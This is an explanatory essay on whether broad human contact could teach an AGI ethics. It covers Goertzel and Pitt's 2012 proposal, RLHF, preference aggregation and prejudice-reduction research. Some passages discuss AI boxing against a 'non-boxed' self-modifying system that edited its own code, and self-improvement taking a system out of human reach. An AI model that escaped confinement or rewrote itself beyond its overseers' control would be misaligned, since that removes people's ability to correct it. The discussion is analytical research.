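# Can contact with many people help an artificial general intelligence learn ethics, and what would that require?

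## What is being proposed, and where does the idea come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can learn and perform the full range of tasks people can. Researchers who expect such systems have argued for decades about how one might come to treat people well. Some want to build in the right rules or goals beforehand. Others put more trust in ethical learning, in which the system acquires moral judgement, and the disposition to act on it, from experience. Ethical learning needs teachers, meaning anyone whose ratings, conversation, conduct or deliberation shapes what the system learns.

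Supporters of the proposal hold that a young AGI would learn ethics better from contact with a large and varied part of humanity than from the small group of developers who built it. Many people would talk with it, react to what it does, interact with one another where it can observe them, and work out together what it should aim at. This contact would begin early, before the system becomes much more capable than the people teaching it. Supporters expect this to make a good outcome more likely, but do not claim it would guarantee one.

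### The 2012 paper

The idea in this form goes back to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). Ben Goertzel helped establish AGI as a research field, and he and Joel Pitt were then working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. The term "Friendliness" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, and describes an AGI that aims to benefit humans.

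Some researchers hoped to prove mathematically that a given design would be Friendly. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can. The proof would probably need mathematics that does not exist yet. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise morality. If the proof depended on facts about the physical world, it would need a formal model of that world too. Goertzel and Pitt therefore aim instead for systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly", though they say nobody can quantify how much any of their nine measures would change that likelihood.

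Four of the nine involve contact with people: rich ethical instruction fitted to the system's stage of development, human involvement while the system improves itself, a tight link to the Global Brain, and discussion that builds consensus between people of divergent views. The Global Brain is the combined system of people, computers and networks, seen as one distributed intelligence. Francis Heylighen, a theorist of the idea, considers engineering AGI secondary to it. Goertzel and Pitt disagree because they expect AGI eventually to outgrow any system in which humans are a significant part. But they suspect that a young AGI may develop quite differently if it draws on the Internet's information and communicates with a diverse section of humanity.

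Goertzel and Pitt see two uses for such a link. One is ethical training by many people in parallel. The AGI would control characters in public virtual worlds, and the people it met there would give it feedback and guidance on its behavior. Goertzel and Pitt model this on the language-learning work of Jeff Orkin and Deb Roy, who had built an online game set in a restaurant. The game recorded what human players did and said to each other, and Orkin and Roy hoped to use this to tie words to the situations in which people use them.

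Because a crowd of strangers will include some poor teachers, Goertzel and Pitt suggest weighting the feedback by social acceptance. They offer two rough measures of it: how often other players come back to a human character, and how often people help the AGI towards its goals. They concede that acceptance is hard to measure. A worse problem is that both measures track popularity, so a charming liar would do well on either.

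They had a smaller version in mind for OpenCog's game characters. Human players would act as teachers in a shared sandbox, rewarding or reproaching the character and explaining why. The character could also watch its teacher deal with other people and other AGIs, and see who was praised or scolded.

The other use is to gather a consensus on human values and feed it into the system's top-level goals. OpenCog, the design Goertzel and Pitt favour, has a few explicit goals at the top and derives its subgoals from them, so somebody has to decide what the top ones contain. Goertzel and Pitt would consult the public by questioning people directly, recording their reactions to real and invented situations, and bringing them into structured discussion. They cite the New Zealand Police, who in 2007 invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki before a draft went to parliament. They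 also mention software that estimates public feeling from social media, but note the suspicion that such estimates miss what a population really thinks. They want a blend of values that each side accepts as keeping the essentials of its own, which they distinguish from an average.

Parallel training shapes how the system behaves from case to case, while the consensus sets its goal. A system could do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by learning good manners from thousands of players while pursuing a goal taken from a badly designed survey.

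Goertzel and Pitt tested neither. The OpenCog characters of the time had top-level demands such as keeping up their energy and reducing uncertainty. They also had a social demand for the company of others, but the developers had not chosen it to promote Friendliness. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that none of the nine measures is well understood. Their paper is best read as a proposal for a research programme, with reasons for pursuing it.

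### Contact against confinement

Goertzel and Pitt describe their approach as "almost the opposite" of "AI boxing", a familiar safety proposal. In AI boxing, developers confine an AGI to a tightly controlled environment and limit its interaction with the rest of the world.

They make the remark about self-improvement in particular. An AGI that understands its own program might rewrite it to become more intelligent, use the added intelligence to rewrite it again, and quickly move out of human reach. Their remedy is for the system to engage with human minds and other AGIs while it changes itself. The more it does so, the less likely it "presumably" is to veer off in an unwanted direction. The remedy depends heavily on that assumption. It also works only if the system has a strong built-in motivation to consult others before it changes itself, which developers would have to supply by some other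 means.

In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) reports the opposing view, Yudkowsky's suggestion that developers should insulate an AGI from the outside world, including the Internet, until it adequately understands Friendliness. Yudkowsky did not think programmers could write Friendliness down as a list of rules, and he too expected the system to learn it through interaction with humans. The two camps agree that people must do some of the teaching, but they disagree about how many people should be involved and how early.

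The contrast is also less stark than the word "opposite" suggests, because a developer can choose separately how many people a system deals with and how much it can do in the world. A character in an online game, for example, can meet thousands of people without being able to move money or run a factory.

### Forerunners

Goertzel's 2002 essay already combines built-in values with taught ones. He worried about which values would survive once a system began to rewrite itself, and guessed that abstract values would last longer than concrete ones. He therefore proposed programming in the most abstract values and teaching the rest. Values such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful were easy to build in, because a program can measure these from the start. Values that depend on recognising life or happiness were harder, because an infant system has no concept of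 either.

For the hard cases, Goertzel described a mechanism in Novamente, the AGI system he was then building. Novamente tried to increase the satisfaction of a component called the PleasureNode. Teachers would raise that satisfaction directly when the system was in the presence of living beings or happy people, and after enough repetitions the system should come to value both. Novamente could not yet perceive whether anyone was happy, and Goertzel put off adding that ability for at least a couple of years. He did not suggest that the teachers should be numerous or varied. He called the whole essay speculation and intuition.

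In 2007, Bugaj and Goertzel moved towards the social setting in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*. They describe how even a simple rule like "do not harm humans" gathers exceptions. Defending one person may mean hurting another, and the perpetrators of genocides have claimed to be improving humanity. They argue that applying a principle well takes a sense of context, which draws on nearly everything else a mind knows, and that humans pass on this skill by living through situations together. They conclude that early AGIs should have minds "primarily shaped by shared experiences with humans".

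One of their five imperatives, experiential groundedness, comes close to an argument for contact with many people. They write that nobody should expect an agent to act on an ethical principle unless it has met many examples of that principle in practice, either in its own dealings or by observation. An agent's own dealings supply only a small number of examples, far fewer than it can get by watching other people. They also recognised that a system that learns by imitation can imitate antisocial behaviour, and that it may notice how often people break the rules they preach.

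### Goertzel's position now

Goertzel makes broadly the same argument in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his October 2025 reply to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. He places the arrival of AGI inside an "evolving global brain" of people and machines, and expects a system to be safer if thousands or millions of diverse stakeholders contribute to its development and govern it. He argues mainly by analogy with open-source software, which he says is often safer than closed software for similar reasons. This claim is partly different from the 2012 one, because people can own or govern a system without teaching it. He again says that nothing can guarantee a good outcome.

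Goertzel's most recent extended statement is in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate on the podcast Doom Debates. He argued that developers should make compassion and benefit to others one of the system's top-level goals, then raise the system by working with it on beneficial projects as it matures. He compared this to bringing up children. The host, Liron Shapira, objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion was there to begin with. Goertzel replied that the capacity is inborn and upbringing brings it out, and that an AGI would likewise need an architecture with the right motivations at its core.

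That is a shift from 2002, when he doubted that developers could give an infant system any value that depends on recognising happiness. In the debate, he does not explain the change. One possible reason is that his current systems include a language model, which already contains a great deal of information about how people use the word "happiness".

He is experimenting with OmegaClaw, a system that joins a language model to a symbolic memory and can rewrite parts of its own code while someone is talking to it. He calls it "a specifically non-boxed system" because much of its usefulness comes from going onto the Internet when it needs a new premise for its reasoning. So far it has open access to information but is some way from receiving moral instruction from a wide public. The early results are mixed. OmegaClaw sometimes misread what its user wanted and occasionally broke itself by editing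 its own code, so the team began having it test changes on a copy first. At the time of the debate, the team had not yet connected the goal system that is supposed to contain compassion.

Shapira also got Goertzel to concede that he has no mathematical argument that a system at roughly human level could keep its goals while modifying itself. Goertzel says he has convinced himself mathematically that a well-designed superintelligence could do so. This concession matters more for the proposal because he and Pitt expected contact with humanity to make a difference at the early, roughly human-level stage.

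### How people shape today's systems

Most of the evidence comes from language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. People already influence these models in several ways, but none quite matches what Goertzel and Pitt described.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of human text, piece by piece. Everyone whose writing is in that text has taught the model something, usually without knowing it. The text includes advice, sermons and court judgments, but also threats and abuse. A model that predicts it well has learned a great deal about what people consider right and wrong, but has no settled tendency to act on that knowledge, because it has also learned to continue the threats and abuse.

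Developers then train the model towards particular behaviour, using the judgements of hired annotators. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The two answers and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single score and tends to score the answers people preferred higher. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

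People are too slow to judge every answer, so the reward model stands in for the annotators on an enormous number of answers that no person will ever read. It conveys only as much human judgement as a single number can hold. Unless the developers also ask for reasons, the data will look the same whether an annotator rejected an answer because it was cruel or because it was too long.

Developers also write down principles for how the model should behave, and people or another model evaluate its answers against them. A few authors can then affect every conversation the model has, no matter who else was consulted.

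Finally, there are a very large number of users. Goertzel and Pitt were thinking of players in online games, and the amount of contact with users is well beyond anything they described.

A language model can talk to a great many people without learning from them, however. Its knowledge and habits lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in ordinary use conversations don't change them. Some products keep notes about a user between conversations, but those notes don't alter the model that everybody else uses. In Digital Disruption's interview *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, Goertzel attributes this limit to backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts a whole network at once in the forms that work at large scale. Companies therefore release one numbered model after another instead of a single system that "just keeps learning". He favours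 an alternative called predictive coding, which can update parts of a network separately, but he admits that nobody has made it work at a very large scale. His own team is pursuing this approach, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat.

A user's remark can teach the next model only if the developer keeps the conversation, selects it, turns it into a training signal (such as a thumbs-up or a new preference pair), and trains on that signal. The developer decides at each step what counts as a lesson. Most users are also not trying to teach, and a person who asks for help with a spreadsheet gives little moral instruction. We therefore can't tell from the number of users how many of them teach.

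All this limits what we can learn about AGI from language models. They are good evidence on how to collect and combine human judgements and whether the result changes behaviour, but much weaker evidence on whether a system that learns continuously and rewrites itself would keep what people had taught it. A standard language model also has no explicit list of top-level goals into which somebody could write a public consensus.

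People could teach an AGI in four ways. They can rate what it does, as annotators do now. They can talk with it, which, unlike rating, lets them explain, object and ask for its reasons. It can also learn from how people treat one another when they are not addressing it, either directly, as in Goertzel and Pitt's sandbox, or through what people have written, as in pretraining. Finally, people can deliberate with each other about what they want and then give the system the outcome.

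## Why might many teachers be better than a few?

A small team of thoughtful developers could use all four channels themselves by rating the system's answers, talking with it, letting it watch them, and agreeing among themselves on its goals. So the proposal needs reasons to think that a large and varied crowd would teach the system better. Supporters have several, which they tend to conflate, and some are much stronger than others.

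### More cases than a rule book can hold

Goertzel and Pitt think that human values, like human languages, are too complex for any compact set of logical rules. If so, a system has to learn much of its ethics from examples, and these need to come from all over human life, because a lesson from one setting can fail in another. The Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines about 1.7 million judgements from crowd workers, gives some idea of the scale. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes it as a textbook of everyday ethics for AI research. One item asks whether it is polite to quit a job without notice.

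By itself, this argument supports using many cases, which a small team could write without consulting anyone, even if it needed a million. The reason to consult many people is that they know their own lives. A night nurse or a tenant farmer runs into moral problems that nobody at an AI company would think to write down, and an outsider who invents a scenario about their work will often leave out the detail that determines the right answer. If this is correct, the variety of the teachers matters more than their number.

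Having few teachers also has advantages, most of which follow from what Goertzel and Pitt themselves recommend. They want instruction to follow the system's development, since a lecture on the nature of justice is little use to a system that hasn't yet learned to share. They also want the system to see its teachers live by their own principles in a variety of situations. Both are easier with a few people who stay for a long time. Strangers who visit for ten minutes can't follow a curriculum, and the system would rarely see any of them twice.

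### When mistakes cancel

Any single teacher makes mistakes, perhaps from misreading the question, being tired or having just had an argument. If teachers err in different directions, averaging their judgements should partly cancel the mistakes. Averaging helps less when the mistakes are similar.

Suppose each teacher scores an action, and each score differs from the correct one by an error. Over the whole population of possible teachers, the errors average out at zero. Call the average squared error of one teacher s² (the variance), and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two teachers. A correlation of 0 means that one teacher's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 means that they always err together. To get the variance of the sum of n errors, add s² for each of the n teachers and r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of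 the average:

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term shrinks as teachers join, but the first does not depend on n at all. With s² set to 1:

| Teachers | Correlation r | Error variance of the average | Worth this many independent teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 19.6 |

Ten fairly independent teachers are better than a thousand who share more of their errors. The last column uses a formula from Clemen and Winkler, reproduced in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* by Broomell and Budescu. By this formula, n experts with correlation r are worth n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, that number stays below five however many people take part.

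Recruiting from different populations helps more than recruiting more people from the same one. If two large populations each have a correlation of 0.2 among their own members but none between the two, averaging many people from one population leaves a variance of about 0.2, while giving both populations equal weight reduces it to about 0.1. With five such populations, it would be about 0.04. Real populations aren't completely uncorrelated, since people everywhere now read some of the same things, so the gain would be smaller. Teachers who can see one another's ratings before giving their own will also tend to converge, which raises the correlation, r.

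All this assumes there is a correct score, and in ethics it isn't obvious what that would be. It could be the judgement a teacher would give when rested and properly informed. Errors are then ordinary slips, and averaging removes them without anyone having to settle whether moral truth exists. If the correct score is instead the average view of humanity, a small office's shared error is the difference between its average view and humanity's, and hiring more people like those already there does little to reduce it. If the correct score is a moral truth that most of humanity could miss, averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, however many teachers there are.

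Another problem is that averaging suits questions where a nearly right answer is almost as good as the right one. Half of a patient's relatives may want the doctor to tell her everything, and half may want him to say nothing. Telling her half the diagnosis may well be worse than either.

### Voting on a right answer

For choices between two options, the corresponding result is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Each voter independently has the same chance of picking the right option, and the majority decides. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to about 25 and 2 per cent. So majority voting in a large crowd greatly magnifies a slight tendency among its members to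 be right or wrong.

Nobody can tell from the votes alone which sort of question they are facing. The theorem also assumes that voters form their opinions independently. Voters who get their opinions from the same sermon or television channel provide much less evidence than the same number of independent voters.

The jury theorem also assumes that one of the two options is right. That is reasonable for many things a young system would have to learn, such as whether a remark was cruel or an apology sincere. It is much less reasonable for questions like whether to bury or cremate the dead, or how much a person owes to distant relatives. A vote on those questions measures how popular each answer is, and more voters make that measurement more precise, but the theorem gives no reason to treat the minority as mistaken.

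### Assumptions that a group shares

A small group has trouble finding errors that all its members share, because the members see only that they agree. The ETHICS benchmark, another dataset of moral judgements, shows how this can happen. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, its makers used English-speaking raters in the United States, Canada and Britain, set thresholds such as agreement by four raters out of five, and threw out ambiguous items. This is sensible quality control if the raters' disagreements are noise. But if all five hold the same local view of, say, what adult children owe their parents, the item passes as a clear case, even though a rater from Lagos or Hanoi might have disputed it.

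When varied teachers disagree, a system can learn which questions need a closer look, though not who is right. This is probably a better argument for having many teachers than the argument that their errors cancel out, because it doesn't assume that majorities are reliable.

Supporters of using many teachers often compare the approach to open-source software, where anyone can inspect the code. Goertzel and Pitt cite the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The comparison is imperfect because a programmer who suspects a bug can usually run the program to see whether it fails, and no such test exists for a suspected moral error.

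The system also has to preserve disagreements between teachers if it is to learn from them. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a system that notices an inconsistency in a teacher's behaviour, asks about it, and discovers a subtlety it had missed. It could do the same with inconsistencies between teachers. A reward model that turns every judgement into a single score provides no way to ask about such differences, and will tend to blur them. Goertzel and Pitt also point out that the Internet encourages people to mix with those who already share their views, and that search engines show them more of what they are comfortable with. A system that adapted to each community separately would encounter plenty of variety, but the members of one community would have no chance to question what another takes for granted.

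### Distrust of elites

Goertzel and Pitt also give a political reason for having many teachers. They distrust "self-appointed elite groups" who claim to know what is best for everyone, even when the members are "genuine saints". A closed project can also fall into worse hands if outsiders take it by force or a member defects in search of personal power.

In *Open Source AI*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, treats the designers of a superhuman AI as humanity's agents, much as legislators act for voters. Agents can serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent, and the usual protection is to let those people see what the agents are doing. Hibbard contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where secrecy has arguably helped. An elite that controls nuclear weapons has reasons not to use them, because using them would destroy productive capacity and the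 elite's own legitimacy. Selfish use of AI would destroy no productive capacity and would add to the elite's power, which it could then use to stop anyone else from building a rival system.

Goertzel, Pitt and Hibbard all acknowledge that openness is risky. Goertzel and Pitt accept that terrorists or other malevolent groups could copy an open-source AGI and turn it into something terribly dangerous. They are somewhat reassured that terrorist groups have made little use of dangerous knowledge that is already public, since the people who join them rarely have the engineering skill. But they can't say how much safety this provides, and they think it is impossible to weigh the risks rigorously. This reassurance also seems weak for a technology that could itself supply the missing skill. Hibbard answers that benign builders must outcompete malicious ones, and he relies on progress being gradual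 enough for democratic governments to react.

Much of this dispute is about publishing code, which is separate from how many people teach the system. A company could keep its code secret, and so out of terrorists' hands, while still letting a million people teach the system. But this would do little to address the worry about elites, because the company would still decide which lessons to use and how much weight to give them. Distrust of elites therefore supports wide teaching only if the public can also see, and preferably influence, how its lessons are used.

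### What contact does to people

Part of the proposal's appeal comes from the familiar hope that getting to know people unlike ourselves makes us treat them better. Psychologists call this the contact hypothesis and have studied it for decades. In 1954 Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share goals, cooperate, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. He warned that with casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble".

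Research on contact between groups at first looked very encouraging. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 nations. People with more contact were less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21. The correlation was −0.29 in programmes designed to meet Allport's conditions and −0.20 elsewhere, so Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help but are not essential. It was also stronger, at −0.28, in samples where participants had no choice about contact, which suggests that the link doesn't arise only because tolerant people seek out more contact. A harder problem was that journals may prefer striking results. Most of Pettigrew and Tropp's checks for this were reassuring, but one method, after adjusting for small studies that seemed to be missing, left no significant overall effect.

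Later reviewers have been more cautious. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, included only the 27 experiments they found that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after the contact began. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people), but by only 0.25 for ethnic, racial, religious and anti-immigrant prejudice. In the three experiments whose researchers had published their analysis plan beforehand, the average reduction was 0.016, which is practically zero. None of the 27 experiments systematically varied Allport's conditions.

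For one of those three, *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018), Scacco and Warren recruited 849 young Christian and Muslim men in a riot-prone part of Nigeria. Some took a 16-week computer course in religiously mixed classes, some took it in classes of their own religion, and some took no course. Prejudice did not change. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes, but this was because the single-religion classes had made their members discriminate more than men who took no course. This is a small piece of evidence that spending time with one's own group can increase discrimination, even where mixing does not measurably reduce it.

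Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) drew on more evidence, from 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants, and counted only the main outcomes that researchers had registered. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a yes-or-no outcome from 50 to 54 per cent. In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. The effects were also weaker for attitudes to the other group as a whole than for behaviour and attitudes towards the people participants had met. In half of the experiments, participants met only one member of the other group, and the median contact lasted an hour, so the results provide little evidence about long and varied contact. Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* reports a larger average effect of about 0.3 across 61 papers and few cases of backlash, but he too found worrying signs of publication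 bias, so Lowe's figure is safer to rely on.

Friendlier feelings are not the same as fairness. The *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* covers 98 studies of people from disadvantaged groups. Those with more intergroup contact perceived slightly less injustice and gave slightly less support to policies meant to repair it. The correlations were only about −0.07, and contact may not be the cause.

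None of these experiments had an AI as the learner. An AGI would not start with human loyalties or fear of strangers, so contact might have less prejudice to remove, or might work in some other way. But the research does undermine confidence that meeting people is enough. If an hour with one stranger changes people's attitudes to that stranger's group so little, developers shouldn't assume that a system that learns to be considerate to its regular users will be as considerate to people it has never met.

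### Has pretraining already supplied the contact?

When Goertzel and Pitt were writing, an AGI project that wanted a large public to teach its system had to recruit one, for instance through an online game. A developer today can object that pretraining already provides this contact, since the training text contains arguments about right and wrong, in many tones, from far more people than any game could attract. On this view, a system that includes a language model needs only a way to bring out what it learned.

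Alizadeh and colleagues tested something close to this. They had four models that had only been pretrained label moral claims as true or false, without any human labels to learn from. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts by giving random labels to a few claims, then adds and revises labels to raise the set's score. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The method occasionally accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor early labels.

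On a sample of 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, every model's labels matched the crowd's at least 81 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the smallest Llama model had scored barely above chance. Training the models on their own labels worked about as well as training them on human ones. On the ETHICS benchmark, the method raised one small model's score on commonsense morality from 67 to 96 per cent. The same model improved much less on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant, rising from 49 to 60 per cent.

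The researchers also checked whether the models would affirm the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 social identities. The models failed on about 12 per cent of statements when asked directly and about 4 per cent with the coherence method, which helped least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. The researchers then trained a reward model on the machine-made labels and used it to train a chat assistant, which won 71.7 per cent of comparisons with an assistant trained from human labels.

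This is good evidence that pretraining leaves a model with a great deal of moral knowledge, and it weakens the argument that many teachers are needed because there are so many cases to cover. A large group of live teachers would waste much of its time on lessons already covered in pretraining, such as that people shouldn't feed spoiled meat to a neighbour's dog, which is one of the ETHICS items.

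The 81 per cent score measures only agreement with crowd workers, and the ETHICS raters came from three rich English-speaking countries. Both datasets had been public for some time before these models appeared, so the training text may have included parts of them. Because the method looks for one coherent view across the whole dataset, it will tend to settle on a single answer where communities disagree, and so lose disagreements that could expose a shared assumption. Apart from the chat assistant, the tests measured how the models label claims, which doesn't show how a system would act when acting well requires sacrifice. Alizadeh and colleagues still call human oversight essential, both to check a model after training and to judge cases in context.

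Live contact could add things that text can't. People can react to what this particular system has just done, including things no writer has described because no machine had done them before. They can also give reasons when it asks and tell it about norms that have changed since the text was collected.

Teachers can also come from places the training text barely covers. The correlation formula gives a rough estimate of how much additional teachers would help. If the people who wrote the text share errors at a correlation of even 0.05, all of them together are worth at most twenty independent teachers, and another million like them would add almost nothing. People who write little, or whose languages have few pages online, could add much more because their errors are less likely to match those already in the text. They are also harder to reach through a chat window, so opening a system to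 anyone would probably bring in mostly people like those who wrote the text.

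## How can a system learn from the ratings of many people who disagree?

Ratings are the easiest form of teaching to collect from many people, because a rater only has to say which of two answers is better. The effect of the raters' disagreements then depends mostly on the formula used to combine their ratings, and the usual formula has some odd consequences.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has seen her sister's husband kissing someone else, and asks what she should do. A rater chooses between answer A, which advises her to tell her sister, and answer B, which advises her to speak to the husband first.

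To fit a reward model to many such choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It links the choices to the score, u, that the model gives each answer:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks A. It is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A's score is 1 point higher, and 95 per cent if it is 3 points higher. Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores until the formula makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. When they then train the main model towards high scores, they add a penalty for behaving too differently from before.

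The formula suits one person who sometimes hesitates. When developers apply it to a crowd, it describes a single user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices at once. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this user "mythical" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, A's score is about 0.4 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether all 100 were nearly indifferent, or 60 felt strongly that the sister should know and 40 thought that telling her would be a disaster. When each rater judges the pair only once, the data don't show which case is true.

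In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. Hidden context often does no harm. They prove that if it adds the same sort of random noise to every answer, the reward model will still rank answers by their average value to the raters. This result applies fairly well to tiredness and careless reading, but not to moral disagreement, because people disagree morally about particular answers.

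### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in the general case, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. They assume unlimited data and raters who see every possible pair equally often.

When the scores fit as well as they can, the number of wins the formula predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had. A higher-scoring answer has better predicted odds against every rival, so it has more predicted wins in total. Ranking the answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

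Suppose there is a third answer, C, which advises the woman to say nothing, and 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, because they think going straight to the sister is the worst thing she could do.

| Answer | Share choosing it over A | Over B | Over C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the sister | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
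| B: speak to the husband first | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C: say nothing | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Raters prefer A to both B and C by 60 to 40, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted formula predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose B over A, when 60 per cent actually choose A. If we remove C, A gets the highest score, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

B is a defensible result. Every rater puts it first or second, while 40 per cent put A last, and B may well be closer than A to the blend of values that Goertzel and Pitt wanted. But it is hard to defend an outcome that depends on including C, which nobody ranks first. A language model usually writes the candidate answers, so the answers it happens to produce can help decide which moral view wins.

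Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would win. To try this, a rater would need to know a good deal about the other answers and the other raters. Ordinary annotators don't know that much, but an organised campaign might.

Comparisons also give little information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps many users a little and hurts a few a great deal. Borda counts tend to give too little weight to such strong preferences. The researchers also prove that when comparisons have hidden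 context, no learning method can always rank options by their average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

### How far short pooled training can fall

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss. They assume that each answer has a value between 0 and 1 to each person, and define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value any system could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that in the worst case people get half of what they could have had. They also assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, using that person's own values multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more.

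If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. That is about 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5, and about 5 when β is 10. It may seem strange that more reliable raters make things worse. But someone who always picks the better answer does so whether it is slightly better or enormously better, whereas a less reliable rater wavers more when the difference is small, and that wavering carries information.

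A version of their construction shows where the loss comes from. Let β be 5. For about 9 per cent of people, one special answer is worth 1 and all the others are worth nothing. For everyone else, the special answer is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.04. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, while the majority leans only slightly against it, so every comparison splits 50–50. A training method therefore cannot identify the special answer, even though that answer's average value is about two and a half times that of any other.

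RLHF does worse than this unavoidable minimum. For large β and with no penalty for drifting, its distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum, and at most on the order of β². With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. The reward model best fits the pairs that raters compared most often. If the penalty keeps the main model away from those answers, the model has to choose among others whose scores may be badly wrong. For some ways of choosing the pairs, the distortion has no upper limit.

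An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback matches the minimum exactly. It uses head-to-head votes rather than scores to look for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no permitted alternative would beat on average. In the example about the sister, it would pick A every time, whether or not C is an option. But 40 per cent of raters like A least, and the method's worst-case guarantee does not prevent it from picking such an answer.

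These results are about worst cases, so they are not estimates of how badly today's chatbots serve people. They do show that adding more raters doesn't guarantee that pooled comparisons will find the best answer, since in the construction above a billion raters would do no better than a thousand.

### Methods that keep the disagreement

One remedy is for the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic. Some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless, and the researchers mixed the two sets without labelling them. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on each set alone, but only 53 per cent when it was trained on the mixture. The drop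 indicated that the scores also depended on something missing from the data, in this case whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

They then scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its spread, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful help, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on harmless requests was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model. Without the cautious scoring, the same version preferred the harmful answer 32 per cent of the time, so the spread helped only once someone had chosen how to use it in the scoring.

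The disagreement in that test came from two sets of instructions, which is simpler than disagreement between people with different morals. Scoring by the bottom 1 per cent also nearly gives a veto to whoever objects most. That is sensible for bomb recipes, but on questions where any definite answer offends somebody, it would probably favour answers too vague to be useful.

Another remedy is to train the system to do better for the group it serves worst. This responds to a warning from Chakraborty and colleagues, cited by Gölz and colleagues, that RLHF can follow a majority and ignore a minority. But somebody has to define the groups first, and the result depends heavily on whichever group is hardest to please. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that the students in their example who needed the grant deserved more weight, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could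 be quite dangerous.

Both remedies still give everybody the same answer, but a chatbot with user accounts can give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a simple case in which half the users value only one answer and the other half value only another. Any single policy achieves an average value of 0.5, while giving each half its own answer achieves 1.

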